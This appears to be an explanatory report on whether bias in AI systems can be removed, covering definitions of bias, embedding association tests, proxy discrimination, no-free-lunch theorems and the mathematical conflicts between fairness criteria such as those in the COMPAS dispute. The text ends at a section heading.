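# Can bias in AI systems be removed? Inheritance, amplification, and remedies for unconscious and context-dependent bias

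## What it means to call a system biased, and to remove the bias

The bias that worries most people in AI is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats social groups, judged against some standard of how it should. Most AI systems today learn from examples produced by people, such as books, web pages, captioned photographs, and records of who got a job or a loan, instead of following hand-written rules. These examples contain people's prejudices and the results of past discrimination. This raises the questions of whether a system that learns from them must also be biased, and whether training can reduce the bias or only pass it on or amplify it.

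Whether bias can be removed from an AI system depends on what "bias" means and how its absence is tested. Many writers say it can't be removed. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system. It uses "bias" to include unrepresentative samples, habits of human thought and even deliberate, helpful tendencies, such as an online shop's guess at what a customer wants. Even if a developer can't eliminate all of these, they can still remove a preference for men from one particular hiring tool.

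### Four senses of the word

Suppose a company trains a program on ten years of its own hiring records and uses it to score applicants for engineering jobs.

The program will have to score applicants unlike anyone in the records, such as a woman with a physics degree, six years in a shipyard and two in software. Countless scoring rules fit the old records equally well but would give her different scores. To choose between them, the program needs an assumption that is not in the records, for instance that each further year of experience adds the same amount. Such an assumption is an inductive bias. A 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden, covers any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples. Learning from examples is impossible without inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems show mathematically, and it is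 not in itself unfair. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, describe a closely related useful tendency in autocorrect, which favours common spellings and so prefers "the" to "teh". They conclude that "bias cannot simply be removed from a working AI system". That is true of the tendency to favour common spellings, but it does not settle whether a bias against women has to stay. They warn that the same learned weights can carry both, which makes the two harder to separate in practice than in theory.

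Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, define statistical bias, another sense of the word, as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. In one of their examples, a bank learns who repays only from the people to whom it gave loans. The hiring program has the same problem, because the company knows how well people did the job only if it hired them. If it seldom hired from small firms, the program's scores for applicants from those firms may be consistently too low. Measurement can also cause errors, as when supervisors' ratings stand in for the quality of someone's work. These errors may affect women, or no protected group at all.

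If the company uses a language model to draft its job adverts, and the model describes the ideal engineer as "he" nine times in ten, that is a stereotyped association, though nobody has yet lost a job through it. Unequal treatment begins when two applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, get different scores. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, define stereotyping as the often harmful use of generalisations about groups, and discrimination as making different decisions about individuals based on protected traits that should have no bearing on the outcome.

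US law distinguishes disparate treatment, when a decision-maker treats someone less favourably because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, when a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a group. A program that deducts points for every career break, whoever took it, could have a disparate impact on women. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under the federal guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues cite, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio under 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

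Mitchell and colleagues point out that even representative and accurate data may record objectionable social structures, which they call societal bias. This challenges Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. Suppose women left the engineering company sooner than men because its managers drove them out. A program that predicted departures perfectly would contain no statistical error, but it would mark women down for the managers' conduct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly objects that defining bias as a gap between the truth and an algorithm's result leaves out both the harm and the social conditions behind it.

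### Three standards for removal

Accuracy does not guarantee fairness, so "removing" bias can mean at least three things. Suppose that women are 10% of the engineers in a model's training text and 20% of the engineers in the country. If 10% of the engineers in the model's stories are women, the stories match its data. At 20%, they match the country and are less imbalanced than the data. At 50%, they represent the sexes equally, whatever the data contain, but overstate the share of engineers who are women. None of these percentages shows how the model would score two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, where equal treatment means giving both the same score.

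People who claim that training can only copy or enlarge bias are measuring bias against the training data. People who want the bias removed usually want the system to match the world or to treat people evenly. Which of these is right depends on what the system is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes the world as it is from the world as it should be, with the example of a bank. A model that forecasts the bank's decisions should reproduce even the biased ones, while a model that advises on decisions may need to depart from them.

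Language models show how much the standards can differ, but understanding the measurements requires knowing how developers make such a model. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. During pretraining, developers run it over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of its sources. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on sample requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use pairs of answers in which the better one is marked, or rewards for good answers.

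Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave post-trained models sentences about 60 occupations with the pronoun missing, and compared the probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In their largest model, the correlation was near 0.5 without further instruction. It fell to about 0 when they told the model to avoid gender stereotyping and had it reason about how to do so, and rose to nearly 1 when they told it to match the statistics and supplied the percentages. They wrote that it is not clear whether a correlation of 0 or 1 is more appropriate. Neither is a complete test, because a model can reach 0 by writing "their" everywhere, and can reach 1 while understating the share of women by the same ten percentage points in every job.

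Ganguli and colleagues also ran a test with only one sensible target, even treatment. They asked the model whether a law student should get a place on a course, and changed only the student's race. Without instructions, the model favored white students by 3%. When they told it not to rely on race and had it reason first, it favored Black students by 7%. Both results miss the target, though they note that some institutions may want the second one to correct for past injustice, where the law allows it.

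The conflict between accuracy and evenness has a mathematical form. In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini image generator was producing black Vikings and Asian Nazis without any request for them, and Google suspended the service. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, took this as their starting point. Consider questions with two possible answers, "men" or "women", and let *a* be the share that a model gets right. Huang and colleagues measure evenness by entropy, a quantity that is 1 when the model gives both answers equally often and 0 when it always gives the same one. They prove that evenness cannot exceed

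−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*).

The ceiling is 1 when accuracy is no better than guessing, which is *a* = 0.5 with two groups and 0.25 with four. At 90% accuracy, it is about 0.47 with two groups and about 0.31 with four. At full accuracy, it is 0 in both cases.

The proof applies only when the same answers have to meet both demands. The question of which sex has the higher life expectancy has a correct answer, but the question of which of four strangers is most likely to have shoplifted does not, if all one knows is their names, ages, sex and race. Huang and colleagues score models for accuracy on questions of fact and for fairness on questions about individuals, so a model can do well at both without contradicting the proof. Requests for "a Viking" and "a doctor" can also call for different standards, and the Gemini pictures seem to result from applying one standard to everything.

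In a recent study, a model missed two of the standards in an unexpected direction, by writing about women too often. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The base model and three successive post-trained versions wrote 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, with the person's gender left open. For nearly every occupation checked, the base model already wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would suggest. After fine-tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model, and after the two later stages they were 2.77 and 3.14 times. (Starting from even odds, a factor of 3.14 means about 76 women in 100.) Yet in the fine-tuning data, mentions of most of these occupations referred to men. The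 model therefore neither copied nor amplified the imbalance in that data, and it overrepresented women relative to the workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

The jobs still ranked in the same order, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely. Gadhia and colleagues examined the fine-tuning data but not the far larger pretraining text, so the source of the shift is still unknown. They also decline to treat the labour statistics as a target for models.

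### Bias without a biased mind

A biased system sometimes has a prejudiced person behind it, but bias can also sit in data, labels, model parameters or procedures without anyone having intended it. This report calls that embedded bias. In 1996, before modern machine learning, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the standard account of how bias becomes embedded. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a short version. It defines a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so neither a random injustice nor a consistent but harmless error counts. It then sorts such bias by its origin.

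Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. It can enter deliberately or despite good intentions. One study found that software designers sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited males better than females. In the hiring example, the bias enters through the records of whom managers chose.

Technical bias arises from the design itself, for instance from the limits of the equipment or the need to turn something vague into a number. One of the workshop's cases was a voting machine that displayed its text well above the eye level of shorter voters, who were more often women, especially elderly women. This could happen without anyone holding any view about elderly women. A hiring program that counts only unbroken years of employment could do similar damage.

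Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers had in mind. Friedman and colleagues mention American educational games that reward competition and so disadvantage children from more cooperative cultures. A hiring program built for one country's school grades may similarly disadvantage applicants when the company opens an office abroad.

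NIST instead classifies bias by type of cause. Systemic bias results from institutions' procedures and practices. Schwartz and colleagues stress that it need not involve conscious prejudice, because a majority following existing rules is enough to produce it. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing and modelling. Human bias consists of systematic errors in people's thinking, including that of the people who build a system or read its output. The two schemes overlap a good deal. Friedman and Nissenbaum would class the managers' old decisions as preexisting bias, while under NIST's scheme they may be systemic bias, human bias or both. A remedy aimed at one cause can leave the others in place. For example, a more representative sample does not change a rule that penalises career breaks.

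### Stated, unstated and changeable bias

Embedded bias is defined by where the bias is located, not by whether anyone would admit to it. Explicit bias, also called conscious bias in people, is bias that a person or model states openly or endorses when asked. A manager who says that women make poor engineers has explicit bias. Implicit bias, often called unconscious bias in people, shows in associations or choices but not in stated views. A manager who sincerely rejects that opinion but still rates women's applications lower has implicit bias. A language model can likewise reject a biased opinion when asked directly but still score applicants in a biased way. Calling this bias "implicit" does not imply that the model is conscious.

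Psychologists cannot find implicit bias by asking people about it, so they use indirect measures. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, the left key might be for men's names and words about careers, and the right key for women's names and words about family. In another round, women's names share a key with careers, and men's names with family. The reasoning is that someone who is faster and makes fewer mistakes in the first round associates men more strongly with careers. The usual score is the difference between the person's average reaction times in the two rounds, divided by the spread of their times. Researchers disagree about what this score measures.

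Bias can also depend on context, appearing, disappearing or reversing when the prompt, task or setting changes. Gadhia and colleagues found an example in OLMo 3 when they generated a second set of 9,600 stories from prompts that stated the person's gender, then measured how much the stories varied in content. In the base model, stories about women varied more than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After post-training, they varied less, by roughly half a standard deviation. This narrowing for women did not appear when the prompt left the gender open and the model filled it in, so an auditor who tested only those prompts would have missed it.

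## How models absorb social patterns from human data

Learning systems pick up social bias mainly by learning which things occur together in their data. It is enough that people describe some groups differently from others, even if nobody writes a prejudiced sentence.

### From neighbouring words to associations

A word embedding method counts how often words appear near each other in a large collection of text, then compresses the counts into a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. GloVe, a popular method of the 2010s, gives each word 300 numbers. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, so "nurse" and "doctor" are similar partly because both appear near "hospital" and "patient". If writers call nurses "she" more often than they call doctors "she", the counts reflect that too.

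The compression keeps whatever helps to predict which words occur together, whether that is a fact about medicine or a habit of describing women. In today's language models, the vector for a word changes with the sentence around it, but training still favours whatever helps to predict the text. If most nurses in the training text are women, a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "the nurse said that" will predict the text less well than one that favours "she".

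Researchers measure such associations with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, the association score is

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

Let *A* be "he" and "man", and *B* be "she" and "woman". If "engineer" has similarities of 0.40 and 0.36 with the male words and 0.22 and 0.26 with the female words, its score is 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14, so it is closer to the male words. If "nurse" has similarities of 0.20 and 0.24 with the male words and 0.46 and 0.42 with the female words, its score is 0.22 − 0.44 = −0.22, so it is closer to the female words.

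Researchers compare two groups of words using an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If "programmer" scores 0.10 and "librarian" −0.10, the two technical jobs average 0.12 and the other two −0.16, a difference of 0.28. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.147, so the effect size is about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

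Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced this test as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test. They applied word lists from published experiments on people to an existing GloVe embedding, trained on 840 billion words of web text. Every association they tested appeared in the embedding. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to words about careers as opposed to family (1.81). They calculated that randomly regrouping the words would produce a difference as large as the one between European American and African American names less than once in a hundred million times.

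They also tested the names from a paired-résumé audit in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, varying only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those names were closer to pleasant words.

Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, a job's closeness to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the US. The same vectors also encoded a preference for white people's names, and nothing in the method distinguished knowledge from prejudice.

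An effect size of 1.41 in an embedding does not mean more prejudice than 1.17 in people, because the first measures variation among words and the second variation among reaction times. The embedding score is also relative. Caliskan and colleagues found that young people's names were more pleasant than old people's, with an effect size of 1.21, but *ML-EAT* (2024), which proposes a more detailed version of the test, points out that both sets of names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

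Associations in the vectors sometimes predict what a system will do, but not always. In a 2016 draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the same researchers put 50 occupations through Google Translate from Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". The translations used "he" for most jobs and "she" for about a quarter, and the embedding predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. But *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites several comparisons in which measures of a model's internal associations did not always match its behaviour in tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect the vectors of many commercial models, so researchers now often ask the model to pair words.

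### When the data misdescribe the world

Despite the correlation of 0.90, models learn a distorted picture of age and gender from human data. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that the internet consistently shows women as younger.

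Guilbeault and colleagues started with 3,495 English words for social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and collected up to 100 Google images for each. They had 6,392 people sort the faces into seven age bands, with three people judging each face. On average, the judges placed women about a third of a band younger than men. Since the judges might have underestimated women's ages, the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities with known birthdays. The women in these photographs were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google images.

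The comparison with official statistics matters more, because celebrities are not a sample of the workforce. It is coarse, since the census figures give age by gender for only five broad industries. But in sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google images of jobs in those industries showed men as older. Each image could be accurate, because the distortion comes from which people the images show.

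Text showed the same bias. Guilbeault and colleagues used the vector for each role in GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to measure how strongly the role was associated with men and with older age. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, so roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

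They then tested what a model does with this association. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 men's and 16 women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men, so the model did not penalize women at every age.

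Guilbeault and colleagues call this amplification, but they did not compare the résumés with GPT-4o mini's training data. The 1.6-year difference therefore shows that the model passes the distortion on, but not whether the model enlarged it.

They also ran an experiment, which 459 Americans completed. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a comparison group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All of them estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had picked a photo of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the comparison group, and those who had picked a photo of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Because participants chose their own pictures, some of this difference could reflect what they already believed. The comparison group also gave lower ages for occupations they thought of as female, but the gap was about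 0.8 years wider among those who had searched for pictures of occupations.

### Why deleting the protected trait fails

Deleting the column for race or sex from the data may not stop a model from learning a bias, because other columns carry much of the same information. Developers in the US usually leave out race, according to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, because American anti-discrimination law favours formal colour-blindness.

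Suppose the hiring company has records of 500 white and 500 Black applicants, all equally qualified. In every part of the city, its managers interviewed 80% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black ones. Of the white applicants, 400 live in the north and 100 in the south. Of the Black applicants, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. The company deletes race from the records and trains a program to predict the managers' decisions from postcode alone.

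In the north, the managers interviewed 320 white and 40 Black applicants, or 72% of the 500 who applied there. In the south, they interviewed 80 white and 160 Black applicants, or 48% of the 500. The program therefore scores northerners at 72 and southerners at 48, even though no manager looked at a postcode. White applicants average 67.2 points and Black applicants 52.8.

Deleting race has narrowed the gap from 40 points to 14.4, since postcode predicts race imperfectly. But if the company interviews everybody who scores above 60, it will interview all the northerners and none of the southerners. That is 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black ones, a wider gap than the managers produced. If the company gives the program more features that differ by race, such as schools or surnames, the program can infer race more accurately, and the scores will move back towards the managers'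 80 and 40.

The company could delete the postcode too, but then it has to decide what else to delete. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* reports that programmers have no agreed definition of a proxy for race, and that someone's online purchases or location data may reveal race better than the postcode does. Some economists propose statistically removing racial information from all inputs, and computer scientists have tried to erase traits from models' internal representations. Others propose ignoring the inputs and judging the results, but according to the article, someone must still decide how large a racial difference counts as discrimination.

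The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the difficulty the Proxy Problem in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), and argues that people have it too. She imagines an academic who assumes that a colleague, Jan, is bad with computers because Jan trusts Fox News. The academic never thinks about age and has no opinion about the elderly. But the typical Fox viewer is about 65, so in practice the academic treats older colleagues as incompetent with computers. A training course that told people to stop judging others by their age would not change this habit.

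### Bias with no stored rule

Proxies make bias hard to filter out. Johnson makes the more basic claim that there may be no biased rule to filter. Her example is *k*-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning methods. The program stores a set of labelled examples. To label a new case, it finds the *k* most similar examples and uses the most common label among them.

Suppose the program has to guess from age alone whether a person is good with computers. The new person is 68, and the five closest examples are aged 63, 66, 70, 71 and 75. Only the 63-year-old is good with computers, so the program answers "bad", as it will for most old people. Yet its code contains only instructions to measure distances and count votes, with no statement that old people are bad with computers. Johnson, who uses the same method to tell skis from snowboards by their length and width, calls such a bias "truly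 implicit".

Better sampling and labelling would fix the bias if it came from unrepresentative examples or prejudiced labels, but not if old people really were worse with computers on average, possibly because society had given them fewer chances to learn.

Johnson thinks human implicit bias may sometimes work the same way. Another of Jan's colleagues sincerely says that the elderly are as good with computers as anyone, but still assumes that Jan needs help with a video call. This colleague might have an unconscious belief about old people, or might just be comparing Jan with the old people they remember, without holding any general belief. Johnson therefore argues in *The Structure of Bias* that philosophers have been mistaken to identify bias with stored stereotypes or attitudes. The argument shows that such a bias is possible, but psychologists would have to find out how many people's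 biases work this way.

Johnson's 2020 paper treats a proxy as any feature that correlates with another, but a footnote calls this only a first approximation. Her later, fuller view draws on externalism, the position that what a mental or computational state is about depends partly on the world outside it. On such a view, studying the program alone could not show whether a postcode stands for race, because the history that tied the postcode to race, such as housing segregation, could matter too. Her CV at Claremont McKenna College (2026) lists the resulting paper as *The Hard Proxy Problem: proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional* (2025). The first "intentional" means "deliberate", and the second has the philosophical sense of "about something".

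Although all this makes bias hard to locate, it may still be removable. The bias in the computer example is easy to change without altering the code. If the programmer adds three people aged 67, 68 and 69 who are good with computers, three of the 68-year-old's five nearest neighbours are now good with computers, and the answer flips. Johnson sees "an avenue for optimism" in adding examples that go against a stereotype, and suggests in another footnote that a program might use race openly to offset the effect of proxies.

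A model with billions of parameters is hard to inspect, but *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing an embedding's biases to their sources. An auditor can also detect unequal treatment, and check whether a remedy worked, by submitting two applications that differ only in the name. This test doesn't require knowing where in the model the unequal treatment arises.

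In a 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued more directly that removing bias is impossible. They claimed that "bias is meaning" because a word's meaning consists of the patterns of its use, including prejudiced ones, so removing the bias would damage the meaning. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in a comment on Narayanan's blog post about the draft, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, published by Princeton CITP. He accepted that "doctor" correlates with men but doubted that maleness is part of what the word means. Bryson replied that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning. The draft's title included the word "necessarily", but the published version's title does not.

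Even if the draft is right about meaning, a system could still treat people fairly. The draft proposes leaving the associations in place and controlling how the system acts on them, as people can learn to do with their own. A model could represent the fact that most nurses are women and still give a male and a female nurse with the same record the same score.

Johnson also worries that removing proxies makes decisions less accurate. Her example is a philosophy department that wants to hire without regard to sex and so relies on publications. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of the papers, so counting papers puts them at a disadvantage. But ignoring papers discards evidence about who is a good philosopher, at least by the usual standards. Johnson adds that those standards may reflect past inequality, and concludes that there are "no purely algorithmic solutions".

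How serious this trade-off is depends on whether the pattern is true and what the system is meant to predict. The internet falsely portrays working women as younger than working men, so a model without that pattern would be both fairer and more accurate. In the postcode example, the program loses accuracy only at predicting the decisions of managers who preferred white applicants to equally qualified Black ones, and a company that wants the best engineers doesn't need to predict those decisions. The philosophy department's problem is harder because a publication record may reflect both a candidate's ability and the obstacles they faced.

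## Proofs and arguments that bias cannot be removed

Some writers go further than Johnson and conclude that AI bias is permanent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manage AI Bias Instead of Trying to Eliminate It*, by advisers at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, calls AI "hopelessly and inherently biased". It argues that AI learns from historical data that are biased against various groups, and that deleting race or sex from the data doesn't solve this because algorithms find proxies for them. It adds that solving for fairness is "mathematically impossible".

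The points about data and proxies explain how bias gets into a model, but they don't show that it has to stay there. The mathematical point is stronger. According to the article, a company could select equal numbers from each group, select the same proportion of each group, or use one threshold for everybody, but these methods usually conflict. If 100 men and 50 women apply, choosing 20 of each means choosing 20% of the men and 40% of the women, while choosing 20% of each means choosing 20 men and 10 women. The company can do either, but not both. The article then advises companies to choose a standard, check the outputs and keep monitoring them, which would be pointless if they could never meet the standard they chose.

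### No-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with the example of someone who eats oatmeal three days in a row and predicts each morning whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls. A person who always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one of the sequences, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight sequences, half the predictions are wrong.

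The same is true of all 128 possible rules, including the rule that each bowl will be like the one before. Whatever a rule predicts for a given day, it will be wrong in half of the sequences that fit the earlier days. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

But this average gives every sequence the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the earlier bowls carry no information about the next one. Real data are not like that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets, unlike almost all randomly generated ones, contain patterns that let a computer compress them well. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The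 networks still learned patterns that held for new cases.

A weaker version of the theorem holds without the equal weights. Every learning method does badly on some problem, so a method that learns from data alone must contain assumptions, called an inductive bias, that suit some problems and not others.

The proof doesn't show that every learner is biased against women or Black people, because it concerns inductive bias, not unfair treatment of social groups. The hiring program could assume that each year of experience adds the same amount, or that people who take career breaks do worse work afterwards. Both are inductive biases, but the assumption about career breaks would probably lower women's scores more than men's, and the company can replace it. The assumption that an applicant's name makes no difference is also an inductive bias, and it makes the program fairer. *No-Free-Fairness*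 (Than, 2026) argues that a learner can't be relied on to perform about equally well for different groups without inductive bias, such as an explicit fairness constraint.

The philosopher Ravit Dotan argues in *Theory choice, non-epistemic values, and machine learning* (2021) that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, accuracy alone can't favour one hypothesis over another. Dotan adds that the theorem makes it hard to justify other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, on purely scientific grounds, and that social or ethical values are the natural basis for choosing between hypotheses. Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 2024. One of her examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms. Treating the male body as typical was simpler, but it led women to take doses that were too high.

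In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg replies that the assumptions can be ordinary factual beliefs. Someone who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic shape can examine a few samples of a salt and infer the shape of the rest without making a moral judgement. Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements enter in practice, for instance when developers choose the training data or decide how to count errors. But a program that reflects value judgements may still treat people fairly, since the decision to count errors about men and women equally is itself a value judgement. The assumption in the sleeping drug case was false as well as harmful, and researchers could have corrected it by studying women.

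### Why fairness criteria conflict

The idea that fairness is mathematically impossible comes mostly from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white people who received it went on to reoffend.

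Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second, given how often each group reoffended. The proof uses four quantities, which can differ from group to group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
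- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program gives *pN*(1 − FNR) of them a high-risk label. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

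FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The program labels 400 of them high-risk, along with 100 of the 500 who do not, so the false positive rate is 0.20. In group B the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend. The program labels 160 of them high-risk, along with 40 of the other 800, so the false positive rate is 0.05. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B.

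The developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the program worse in another way. If the program wrongly labelled 160 people in group B as high-risk instead of 40, the rate would be 0.20 in both groups, but a high-risk label would be right only half the time in group B. If it labelled only 125 people in group A as high-risk, 25 of them wrongly, the rate would be 0.05 in both groups and precision would still be 0.8, but the program would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A.

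Chouldechova analysed the COMPAS risk scores of 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

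How much this matters depends on what happens to people with a high-risk label. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, then with the gap of 0.15 in the example, non-reoffenders in group A serve an average of 1.8 months more than those in group B. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, in which case a high-risk label may be a benefit. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

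The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same base rate or if the program predicts perfectly. The formula also allows a program that never labels a non-reoffender high-risk. Its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, even if it misses some reoffenders. When base rates are close, the conflict is small. In the example, base rates of 0.50 and 0.45 would give false positive rates of 0.20 and about 0.16.

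Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. They also wanted the average score to be the same in both groups for reoffenders, and the same in both groups for non-reoffenders.

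A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or equivalently *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*.

If the groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation holds for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Every reoffender then scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

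The same limits exist outside AI. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to scores that people produce, so a court that replaced COMPAS with a judge's estimates would face the same conflict. Researchers showed in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test can't all hold at once, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026).

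Selecting the same share of each group (statistical parity) also conflicts with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that when base rates differ, a program can satisfy both only by selecting people at random. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much unfairness is unavoidable if the program does better than that. They measure the program's informativeness by subtracting its false positive rate from the share of reoffenders it labels high-risk. The difference between the groups' selection rates, plus the larger of the differences in their error rates, must be at least the informativeness multiplied by the difference in base rates. Suppose the false negative and false positive rates are both 0.2 in each group. The informativeness is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the base rates differ by 0.3, so the minimum is 0.6 × 0.3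 = 0.18. The program labels 50% of group A and 32% of group B high-risk, and its error rates don't differ between the groups, so its total is exactly 0.18.

Base rates can change, and the recorded ones may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in recorded base rates comes from policing. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* suggests tackling the social causes of unequal base rates, which would remove the conflict.

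Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of tests can certify a model as fair. In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review, a lender wants to offer credit equally to men and women, and to disabled and non-disabled people. An algorithm could pass both tests by approving only men who use wheelchairs and women who don't, so that no disabled woman ever gets a loan. The lender could add a test for disabled women, but if the data about the two groups being compared differ at all, the model will always fail some further test. However, Matsui Smola and Smola count almost any comparison between groups as a test. If men and women who apply for a job live at different average distances from the office, that difference counts as a violation, even if it harms nobody.

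### Models with no fixed purpose

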